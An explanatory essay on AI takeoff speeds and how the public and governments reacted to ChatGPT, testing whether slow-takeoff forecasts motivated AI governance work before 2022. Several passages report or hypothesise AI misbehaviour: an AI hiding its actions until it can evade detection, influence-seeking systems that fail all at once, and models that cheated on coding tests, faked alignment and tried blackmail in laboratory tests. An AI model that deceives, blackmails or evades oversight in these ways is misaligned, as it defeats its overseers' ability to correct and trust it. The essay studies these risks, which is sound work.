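# How the public and governments react to visible jumps in AI capability, and whether early slow-takeoff advocacy prepared AI governance before ChatGPT

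## What do "slow takeoff", "Overton window" and "visible capability jump" mean?

Public and official attention to artificial intelligence (AI) comes in bursts. Researchers may watch the technology improve for years, with few others noticing, before a single system makes its abilities plain to everyone. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT did this in November 2022, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos drew another burst of attention in April 2026. How governments respond depends partly on the policy work already done. AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company rules that steer AI and the research behind those measures, existed as a small field before ChatGPT. There is some disagreement in the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and advocates who work mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI) about why the field existed.

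The dispute arose in a discussion of Lukas Gloor's May 2024 post, *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*. Gloor argued that many people worried about AI had been poorly prepared for a "chat-gpt moment", in which those who had paid no attention suddenly felt where the technology was heading. Ambitious policy requests became much easier to make afterwards. Gloor thought such a moment had become foreseeable, at least as a possibility, sometime between the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020).

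A commenter replied that some governance efforts had existed before ChatGPT, and credited this "in large part" to people "like Paul" who had said that takeoff could be slow. The commenter was referring to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was working at OpenAI when he argued for slow takeoff in 2018. The commenter had also expected the public to become concerned, but thought this was more likely to happen after a large AI accident than after a chatbot launch.

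This is the claim to test. It is about whether the forecasters' work led to some governance work, not whether that governance work was any good. "In large part" makes the claim causal, so it is false if the same people would have done the same work for other reasons. Saying that takeoff *could* be slow is also weaker than saying that it will be.

Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why a forecast about the shape of AI progress might lead people into policy. If AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful almost overnight, there is little warning and the first developer controls the outcome, so the preparation that matters is technical and must be ready beforehand. If weaker systems spread through the economy first, governments and large companies have time to act and nobody has sole control, so it makes more sense to build the capacity to influence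 those governments and companies. This reasoning makes the link to policy plausible, but it isn't evidence of what motivated anyone in, say, 2018.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People expect this because of a feedback loop, which *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates with programming assistants. An assistant that does 1% of the work of creating the next AI system speeds that work up a little. Later assistants might do 5% or 50% of the work, and an AI that can do anything humans can could do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies.

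In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take, calling them fast if they take minutes to days, moderate if they take months or years, and slow if they take decades or centuries. Christiano focused instead on what happens before the strongest AI exists. In Christiano's slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the economy for years before that point. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from minor importance to overwhelming ability in days, weeks or months.

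Christiano also proposed a test, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in a published chat log. Takeoff counts as slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. A companion version has an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubles in *T* years at a steady rate, yearly growth is 2^(1/*T*) − 1, which gives these rates:

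| Output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the recent pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "complete" matters in the test because any economy that has just doubled in one year has also at least doubled over the last four, provided it did not shrink in the other three. Without the requirement that the four years come first, every takeoff would pass as slow. If the world economy grows at 3% a year and then doubles in twelve months, its output rose by less than 13% in the four years before the jump, so the takeoff was fast. In a takeoff that only just passes as slow, output grows at 19% a year, doubling over four years, and then doubles again in the fifth. Output has then quadrupled in five years, which would take about fifty at the recent pace. That would hardly seem slow to people living through it, and on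 Bostrom's scale it would probably count as moderate.

Economic output is an imperfect measure of takeoff speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI may improve gradually but appear suddenly in economic statistics, because the part of the economy that AI drives is tiny until near the end. Suppose that part starts at a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year while everything else stands still. Total output then grows by about 1% in the first year, 9% in the second, 82% in the third and 450% in the fourth. The AI sector grows at a constant rate throughout, but the growth in total output does not meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast-takeoff view, objects instead that regulation and reluctance could keep useful AI out of the economy, so that output stays on its old trend until the end.

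### Why "slow" misleads

Christiano described slow takeoff as AI having a larger impact on the world, sooner. "Sooner" here is relative to the arrival of superhuman AI. If superhuman AI arrives in 2040, for example, a slow takeoff would mean upheaval during much of the decade before, whereas with a fast takeoff those years would look fairly ordinary. Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous because the arrival date isn't fixed. People who expect slow takeoff usually also expect superhuman AI to arrive later, so the large impacts they predict may also come later, counted from 2021. Both points are correct, but they rely on different comparisons. Christiano's is more useful for governance because governments can only respond to what AI does before the strongest systems exist.

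The word "slow" can also mislead people outside the debate. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) describes having long assumed that a slow takeoff would take more calendar time. It may well take less, because AI helps to build better AI throughout a gradual takeoff but only towards the end of an abrupt one. Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", and feared that policymakers who hear "slow" will conclude that powerful AI is a long way off. That confuses the speed of takeoff with timelines, the forecasters' term for how long it will be until powerful AI arrives. Someone can expect takeoff to begin next year and still expect it to be slow.

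### The forecast and the strategy

"Slow-takeoff advocacy" can mean arguing for a forecast or for a strategy, and confusing the two can lead to mistakes about the history. The slow-takeoff forecast is the prediction that takeoff will be slow. Alexander reports that Christiano, who held this forecast, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. The slow-takeoff strategy is to try to make takeoff slow, for example by releasing AI systems early and step by step.

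OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known statement of the strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. Altman wrote that many at the company thought short timelines combined with a slow takeoff would be safest. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument. A gradual takeoff gives safety research and regulation a chance to keep up. It is also more likely if it starts early, while few companies lead the field and before a large overhang builds up. An overhang is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that somebody could later exploit all at once. A month during takeoff is also more useful than a month before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly and lawmakers have something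 concrete to react to. The argument concludes that moving faster now may allow more time during takeoff.

The two people who wrote this reconstruction did not fully accept the argument. One reader objected that nobody can just choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can really only make the takeoff happen sooner. The writers largely conceded the point.

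Someone can accept the forecast but reject the strategy, reasoning that if takeoff will be slow anyway, there is no need to hurry it along. The commenter's claim is about the forecast. If OpenAI's releases alerted governments to AI, that is evidence about the strategy, but almost no evidence about why anyone took up governance work before the releases.

### Visible to whom?

A visible capability jump is an advance in AI that people outside the field can see or try for themselves, whether or not experts found it sudden. ChatGPT is the standard example. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a research paper in 2020. The change in November 2022 was in access. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ChatGPT's web page, which was open to anyone, with earlier releases through technical papers or restricted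 programming interfaces. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, according to RAND, a US research organisation.

Public access alone does not guarantee wide attention, though. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E reached the public before ChatGPT and caused far less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that text matters to more occupations than pictures do, that machine-written text is harder to recognise, and that Microsoft's backing lent ChatGPT weight. These guesses are reasonable, but their study was not designed to test them.

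A jump in what the public sees is therefore poor evidence of a jump in the technology. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, it produces a paper in a minor journal. The year it goes from 66 to 200, it changes everything in society, although the rate of improvement is the same. Test scores can also make steady progress look sudden. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 in which apparently sudden new abilities turned into smooth improvement once the researchers stopped scoring answers as simply right or wrong. So ChatGPT could startle the public without contradicting Christiano's forecast. A slow takeoff should produce many such surprises, provided companies give the public access to their systems.

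That proviso matters because experts do not see everything either. The same RAND report, whose text was mostly drafted by language models under human direction, argues that AI companies are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up their own research, and that outsiders would have to infer it from indirect and much less reliable signals. So people inside a company may be familiar with an advance that specialists know only as a rumour and legislators have not heard of.

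### The Overton window

Gloor described what followed ChatGPT as a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to propose at a given time. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. According to the Mackinac Center's *Larry Reed and Joe Lehman on the Overton Window and Joe Overton*, he needed to explain what a think tank does in order to persuade people to support the centre. He arranged the possible policies on a subject from less free to more free, using a vertical scale so that nobody would mistake it for left and right.

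The first model of the Overton window was a legal pad with the numbers 0 to 100 down the side and a plastic strip through which only 30 to 60 showed. Overton's colleague Joseph Lehman explained to Michigan Capitol Confidential that anyone who wanted a 20% tax rate would first have to move the window by sliding the strip until it showed 20 to 50. Overton called it the window of political possibilities. After he died in 2003, colleagues renamed it the Overton window.

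Everyday use of the term tends to omit two features of the original concept. First, the window contains policies, so growing awareness of a risk is not by itself a shift. Second, politicians do not normally move the window. It moves when ideas change in the society that elects them, according to the centre's own account, which The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes. On this account, a visible jump in AI capability makes new policies safe to propose only if it changes what voters will accept. The concept cannot be used to predict which of the acceptable policies will become law, or how soon.

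### Focusing events, policy windows and the attention cycle

Political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) used earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to examine focusing events, which are sudden, widely noticed events that push an issue onto the political agenda. In Birkland's definition, a focusing event is rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, and becomes known to officials and the public at practically the same moment. Officials and established interests therefore lose their usual head start. The response depends a good deal on who is organised to press for action. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers was ready to do so after earthquakes, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes.

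On this account, a visible capability jump should quickly raise AI on the agenda, and raise it further where an organised group is waiting to use it. ChatGPT's launch was not a disaster, but Rauchfleisch and colleagues extend the concept to impressive feats and staged product launches. This is reasonable for explaining attention, but it makes the theory somewhat less predictive. Legislators who see an oil spill know that something has gone wrong, whereas those who see an impressive product may just as easily decide that their country needs more of it.

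John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes problems, proposals and politics as three streams that develop largely independently. Specialists refine proposals for years, often with no particular crisis in mind, while public mood, elections and changes of personnel follow their own course. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change allows someone to join all three streams. It soon closes, because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, fail and give up, or turn to the next event. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a good example. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the tanker ran aground.

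After a visible capability jump, Kingdon would expect new law mainly where a workable proposal already exists and the politics allow it. The commenter's claim matters most under this theory, because if windows are short, people who drafted proposals before 2022 because they expected a slow takeoff could have had disproportionate influence. A window could help a ready plan to subsidise data centres as much as a proposal for restraint.

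Anthony Downs gave a gloomier account in a 1972 essay on environmental politics, which described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, a problem worries only experts. Then some event alarms the public, who are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Interest declines as people realise what they would have to give up to solve it and who benefits from the present arrangement, so attention can fade even if the problem remains unsolved. After that, the issue gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. If AI follows this cycle, attention will spike after each visible jump and fall once restraint requires sacrifices, such as slower growth or the loss of a tool people rely on. But Downs thought that agencies and programmes founded during the alarm usually outlast it.

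### Opinion and salience

Downs's cycle concerns salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, rather than opinion, which is what they think about it. A voter may tell pollsters for years that the government should regulate AI without ever letting the issue affect their vote. Asking people whether they are more worried or more excited about AI measures opinion, while asking them to name the country's most important problem comes closer to measuring salience. A politician deciding whether to spend a year on a bill needs to know both.

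A visible jump can move either without the other, and it can also change who takes part in the debate. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users, from its launch until February 1, 2023. The discussion grew more critical over those two months, mostly because new people joined rather than because people changed their minds. People with programming and mathematical skills had joined early and tended to be enthusiastic, and they largely kept their views. People who wrote for a living joined later and were more sceptical. Twitter users are not representative of any electorate, but anyone who infers public opinion from the tone of a growing debate can likewise mistake an influx of new participants for a change of opinion.

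## What did each side expect society to do before superhuman AI arrived?

The slow-takeoff forecast is about technology and economic growth, but using it as a reason to work on governance also requires assumptions about how people behave. The argument holds only if weaker AI becomes economically important some years before the strongest AI exists, people outside the field notice, and governments still have time to act. Work done before anyone was paying attention must also improve what governments do, because otherwise it would make as much sense to wait.

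Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold, so people who agree about takeoff speed may still disagree about whether governance work is worthwhile. Writers on AI risk argued over every one of these steps before ChatGPT.

### Why preparation might pay

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a slow takeoff, which for him means one lasting decades or centuries, would leave time for politics to adapt. New experts could train, people who were losing out could organise, and countries that feared an arms race could negotiate treaties. But he did not think that a slow takeoff made early preparation more valuable, because better solutions would appear along the way and make most of the earlier ones obsolete.

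The case for early governance work is stronger if takeoff lasts months or years, which Bostrom called moderate. People would have too little time to build new political systems, but they could apply existing ones to the new problem. Christiano's "slow" takeoff mostly falls in this range. Bostrom thought a moderate or fast takeoff more likely than a slow one. He expected human-level AI to attract investment and then do much of the research itself, and he thought further improvements might become easier to find. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to his book, summarises this argument but finds it unconvincing.

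Even a gradual takeoff could leave little time to prepare. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports the researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. A commenter on Nate Soares's post *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) says campaigners commonly allow six to ten years to get a major reform enacted. If both figures are roughly right, a campaign that starts when AI reaches the 20% threshold will finish after superhuman AI arrives.

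The value of policy work also depends on how likely a slow takeoff is. The invented figures below show how many percentage points a funder might expect to take off the chance of catastrophe by spending the same sum on different kinds of work.

| Work funded | If takeoff is slow | If takeoff is fast | Expected value at 10% chance of slow takeoff | Expected value at 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
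| Policy | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Technical safety | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Policy, if early work adds little | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

If slow takeoff has a 10% chance, policy work is worth 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 points. At 70%, it is worth nearly four times as much, and more than technical work. The two are worth the same at about 36%, so on these figures a funder could prefer policy work while still thinking fast takeoff more likely.

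The bottom row changes only the assumption that early policy work achieves a lot if takeoff is slow. If that work achieves only 0.2 points, technical work is the better choice however likely slow takeoff is. The figure might be that low because governments might waste the time they have or, conversely, because so many capable people might start working on the problem that the early work hardly matters.

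In an essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord expected concern about AI to spread through society during a slow takeoff. They thought support for safety work might then match or exceed support for work on climate change. That could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before, by researchers who could see the kind of AI they were dealing with. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore wanted a slow takeoff but advised safety researchers to concentrate on a fast one, because less safety work would be done in that case.

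Suppose that a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much research as a fast one, and that the value of one more study falls in proportion. Someone who is 70% confident of slow takeoff should still expect about 43 times as much benefit from a study aimed at fast takeoff as from one aimed at slow takeoff (0.3 × 1 against 0.7 × 0.01). This reasoning is about technical research, and policy may differ. Newcomers can read the existing research in a few weeks, but they cannot gain ten years' seniority in a government department that fast. Early governance work is most valuable where it produces things like seniority, which money and attention cannot provide later.

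### What gradualists expected

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted that the world would already be in upheaval by the time extremely powerful AI arrived, and that people would probably all be "freaking out". It would be obvious that AI was about to transform the world well before it could kill everyone, and policymakers would have time to understand and respond. But all this would happen within a few years, while the world was changing very quickly, and people could easily fail if they had not prepared. Christiano, whom Gloor's commenter credited, was thus using the forecast to argue directly for early preparation.

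Christiano was less hopeful about society's response in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one scenario, companies and governments use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and gradually lose the ability to pursue the ones they care about. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and educated people can't agree on whether things are going well. In another scenario, AI systems that have learned to seek influence behave well until a shock makes many of them fail at once.

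Christiano thought people would broadly understand this second danger but might not act without a clear warning shot, an AI incident or demonstration alarming enough that it might change behaviour before a catastrophe. If companies were good at fixing small failures, a medium-sized one might never happen. So even on a gradualist's account, years of visible AI progress do not guarantee that anyone will do much about the danger.

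In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, published in early 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that this mattered for how researchers should choose their work. If takeoff was fast, the danger would never look much more obvious than it did in early 2022, and people who already worried about extinction would do most of the research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. If takeoff was slow, weaker systems would misbehave in similar ways and companies would want to fix them. Researchers working early should then look for the parts of the problem that companies would neglect, which meant predicting what would become obvious, to whom, and when.

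Shlegeris had come to think that companies would try simple versions of several well-known alignment proposals anyway, such as having AI systems debate each other or using existing AI to help people evaluate new AI. In his view, Christiano and others had mostly contributed by working out how far such methods could go. By the same reasoning, a policy proposal is hardly worth drafting years ahead if every government would make it after the first scare.

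Shlegeris was already mostly persuaded of slow takeoff, but had grasped its full implications only a few days before writing. If an alignment researcher could believe the forecast for some time without changing plans, the spread of that belief before 2022 is weak evidence that it changed other people's plans.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) against people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until AGI was visibly close. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that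 people check how others are reacting, see them looking calm and stay put to avoid seeming foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than visible smoke, but people can leave without embarrassment when it sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky predicted that AI would produce warning signs but no clear alarm, because people can always explain away an impressive result. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Yudkowsky suspected that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was a more important sign, but admitted that nobody could prove it.

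Experts could not be expected to settle the matter either. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. A survey of 352 machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* within 44 years, but the estimate was 121 years when the question was about every *occupation*.

The essay also predicts that leading researchers would keep dismissing the danger almost to the end, because they would judge by how hard their own work felt. Any general panic would be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film, and would focus on fairly trivial dangers. Institutions that ignored the early signs would also handle the later ones badly, which Yudkowsky called the "law of continued failure". In his example, a country that protects bank accounts with nine-digit passwords would not become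 competent just because thieves stole a hundred million of those passwords.

Yudkowsky did allow that there might be more events like Bostrom's book and Elon Musk's tweet about it, which had already heaved "a rock through the Overton Window".

Most of this argument holds even if takeoff is slow. If AI improves a little every month, there may be no particular month in which it becomes respectable to worry. So the fire-alarm essay also challenges gradualists, who need people to notice in time.

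### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano. They disagreed first about the economy. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. Christiano had assumed that an AI slightly worse than the most powerful one would have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky thought a precursor could contain almost all the necessary ideas and still change almost nothing. He asked for an example of a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached 10% of Amazon's value.

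Yudkowsky also gave reasons outsiders might not see the danger coming. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. If it did give itself away, its operators might be pleased that it had learned to avoid behaviour they disliked.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection, based on Covid, to Christiano's remark about everyone freaking out. The pandemic had certainly alarmed the world, he wrote, but rich countries were not rushing to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He argued that people in the AI safety community enjoy imagining a big event that proves them right and gets all their favourite policies considered, but that politicians react in their own ways.

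The Covid example is a good objection to anyone who assumes that alarm leads to sensible policy, but Christiano had not assumed this and had written that people could easily fail unless they prepared. His argument for governance work only requires that prepared people can make a clumsy response somewhat better, and the Covid example doesn't show that they can't.

### Warning shots and gain-of-function research

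Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the Covid comparison into a test. In early 2021, he was advising members of the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence to look for the best ways to help others and overlaps heavily with the AI safety community. He advised them to practice for AI by getting governments to take biological risks seriously. In particular, they could try to stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more transmissible.

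By October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT, Soares judged that advisers trying to restrict gain-of-function research had achieved approximately nothing, even though their problem was far easier than AI. Few scientists do this research, governments often fund it, and a pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone who expects governments to behave sensibly after an AI warning shot should therefore explain why sensible advisers will have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

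Soares considered the explanation that the effective altruists were new to biological policy and would be more senior by the next pandemic. He had some sympathy for it but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

Readers objected that Covid is only one case. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Soares on LessWrong that governments are large and inconsistent, and may do well at something hard after failing at something easier. Others mentioned the work to fix computer systems before the year 2000 and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. But one commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. AI will probably be harder to give up than chemical weapons, which turned out not to be very useful in modern war, or the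 gases that damaged the ozone layer, for which industry had substitutes.

Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, hoped that a warning shot would change how AI companies behave, and had never relied on governments to respond. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, 50% that the AI safety community would have a good plan ready, 35% that it would have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and 5% that the plan would make the difference between catastrophe and a good future. Multiplied together, these give about 0.7%, which Lifland considered high for a single way of reducing AI risk. Two of the four steps, having a plan and having influence, depend on preparation.

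One reader asked whether Soares would reconsider if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. They did not, but the United States eventually acted. In *Caring, the problem within*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson writes that the problem took 13 years to solve and that the breakthrough came from a very unexpected source, an executive order by President Trump. Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia did not follow. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how scientists kept the argument among themselves for years until Covid made it political.

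Soares was right that there would be no global ban, but wrong if he meant that the pandemic would have no effect. The effect took about five years and came through party politics rather than the orderly response that advocates of preparation have in mind. Covid was also a hard test, because experts still disagree about whether a laboratory leak played any part in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any AI disaster people survive will probably involve a fairly weak system, so companies can present it as a reason to build better AI. But they allow that even a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government already wanted one. They cite the invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks as a precedent. Iraq had little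 to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used the opportunity.

Here two people who have long expected a fast takeoff recommend early political preparation, for much the reason Kingdon's theory of policy windows would suggest. So people can come to governance work without believing in slow takeoff. Few people seem to have taken their advice. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that the old assumption of no meaningful warning now looks weaker, but that almost nobody is working on what to do when a warning comes. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines possible AI-caused pandemics, military incidents and attacks on infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none would produce an adequate response.

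### Which predictions came true?

Gloor concludes that the fire-alarm essay was wrong in at least one key respect, because AI improved gradually enough that ChatGPT startled the public well before AI could transform the world. The essay left little room for this. Yudkowsky treated an AI that seems smart in conversation as practically the same as AGI, and imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI still pointing out that no machine could hold a sensible conversation. Machines could do so by late 2022, years before AGI. The public was also reacting to a real advance in AI rather than to a film.

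The essay's narrower claim has held up better. Gloor notes that many experts changed their minds after ChatGPT, but that people still debated in 2024 whether there was a consensus on taking short timelines seriously. ChatGPT made it much easier to talk about AI risk without embarrassment, but it did not create the shared certainty that Yudkowsky meant by a fire alarm.

Christiano was right that people would notice AI before it became superhuman, but the argument for governance work expected them to notice because AI had become economically important. Instead, they noticed in 2022 because they could try a chatbot, when AI still made little difference to the economy. The large economic effect came later. Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, cites a figure in *What just happened?* (August 2026) that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months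 of 2025. Governments therefore had a reason to act earlier than the argument required.

People who accepted that AI progress would be gradual did not necessarily foresee how the public would react to it. Gloor thinks forecasters can predict a narrow measure well without considering how people will respond to it. Early in the Covid pandemic, Gloor expected countries without lockdowns to do much worse than those with them. The difference was smaller because people who read about crowded hospitals stayed home anyway. Similarly, someone could correctly predict language models as good as ChatGPT while imagining that the public would ignore them.

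People discussing AI safety made a similar mistake about companies. They spent a lot of time on whether a superhuman AI could escape onto the internet, but companies connected much weaker systems to the internet because it was profitable. Gloor believes that if people had foreseen this, they could have started earlier on industry-wide safety tests tied to an agreed slowdown. The slow-takeoff forecast could have prompted this governance work but, at least for many people, did not.

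Shlegeris was largely right to expect that weaker systems would misbehave in recognisable ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list models that cheated on programming problems, pretended to share their developers' aims, and tried blackmail in laboratory tests. Companies work on such problems, as Shlegeris predicted. But Yudkowsky and Soares complain that companies just retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, and they call the wider response "a collective shrug". Soares's prediction is harder to judge, because no AI disaster has come close to the scale of Covid.

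### How the forecast has fared

Yudkowsky's early expectations were very different from what has happened so far. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky thought AI would go from roughly human-like to unimaginably intelligent in somewhere between a few hours and a few years. Ngo writes in a post that events have vindicated Christiano's arguments for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. Ngo does not always side with Christiano, and in the same post criticises Christiano's decision to work at OpenAI and his arguments for some of the research there.

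But the vindication is incomplete, because it mostly concerns the period before takeoff. Gloor warns that progress may be gradual before AI becomes transformative without staying gradual to the end. Yudkowsky's view also allows for years of useful but limited AI, followed by a system that crosses some critical threshold. World output is still growing at an ordinary rate, as Yudkowsky would expect right up to the end and Christiano would expect until takeoff begins. Ngo reports that several researchers, including Christiano in non-public talks, now take seriously the possibility that AI will soon improve itself very rapidly through better software alone. Ngo does not expect this.

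Short timelines would also leave little room for the period of AI-driven growth that Christiano described in 2018. If world output grew by 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2029. So if AI took over before the end of 2029, the economy would probably still look fairly normal at the time, and governments would have had only the years since ChatGPT to prepare.

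## What AI governance work existed before ChatGPT, and why was it started?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a few research centres were already working on how to govern advanced AI. China had rules for recommendation algorithms, the European Union was negotiating a broad AI law, and the United States had just restricted the sale of powerful AI chips to China. People who worried about advanced AI had started or funded most of the research centres. The laws mostly came from officials with other concerns, such as discrimination, control of information and military competition.

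Many of the founders gave their reasons publicly at the time. Several mentioned takeoff speed, but hardly any argued that takeoff would be slow, and the most important early funder worried more about fast progress.

### Open Philanthropy's case for AI risk

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an American grantmaker that mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The field was tiny when Open Philanthropy published a brief investigation of AI risk in August 2015, after several years of informal discussion. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

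The investigators thought that AI might progress surprisingly fast and leave society underprepared, but they considered it highly uncertain how quickly it would go from subhuman to superhuman. They noted that chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. They also thought that narrow AI might change the world a great deal before general AI existed. They favored preparing regardless of how fast AI would progress, because the risks were plausible and the stakes enormous.

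In May 2016, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. The main new consideration was his estimate, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), of at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) would arrive within 20 years. Without that estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a less urgent one.

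Karnofsky relied heavily on three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had tried to list the main unsolved problems in AI, and the list did not seem especially long. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, might be enough for AI to outdo people in many fields. If so few are needed, such AI is more likely to arrive both early and abruptly.

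Karnofsky discussed speed more directly in a companion post for Open Philanthropy. He wrote that rapid and unexpected progress would make the risks worse, because society would find it harder to anticipate them and adapt. He gave lower priority to job losses and inequality, partly because they would probably develop gradually and leave opportunities to respond. He therefore treated gradual change as a reason for a funder to focus on other problems, which is close to the opposite of the reasoning that Gloor's commenter had in mind.

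Karnofsky agreed with the gradualists on one point, that many people would be intensely aware of the benefits and risks by the time transformative AI was close. But the argument for funding policy work in 2016 was that few people were doing it and that philanthropists are good at supporting a field for many years before it produces results.

That policy work was not meant to produce regulation soon. Karnofsky thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, since it might slow useful systems that posed little danger or drive research abroad. He also thought people paid to discuss the misuse of AI might seek attention for the issue and so bring on premature rules. He was still interested in funding credible analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if the analysts simply argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

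The companion post mentions Christiano only for his blog posts on technical safety research, and *Takeoff speeds* didn't appear until almost two years later. These documents can't rule out a private influence, though. Karnofsky wrote that the timelines estimate drew on many undocumented conversations, and Christiano was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers by 2017. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the organisation's later account of its motives, is consistent with the 2016 posts and describes an earlier concern about "the risks posed by rapid AI development".

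### Allan Dafoe and GovAI

The political scientist Allan Dafoe started the AI governance research group now called GovAI at Yale University in 2016, according to the group. Other accounts give 2018 as its founding year because it became a centre within the Future of Humanity Institute then. Like Karnofsky, Dafoe argued that the work was urgent because of how soon advanced AI might arrive and how much was at stake. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists in Boston, he said that superhuman AI would probably arrive in strategically important areas within several decades, and that some experts thought it would take only two decades. He said it could destabilise international politics and perhaps threaten human survival.

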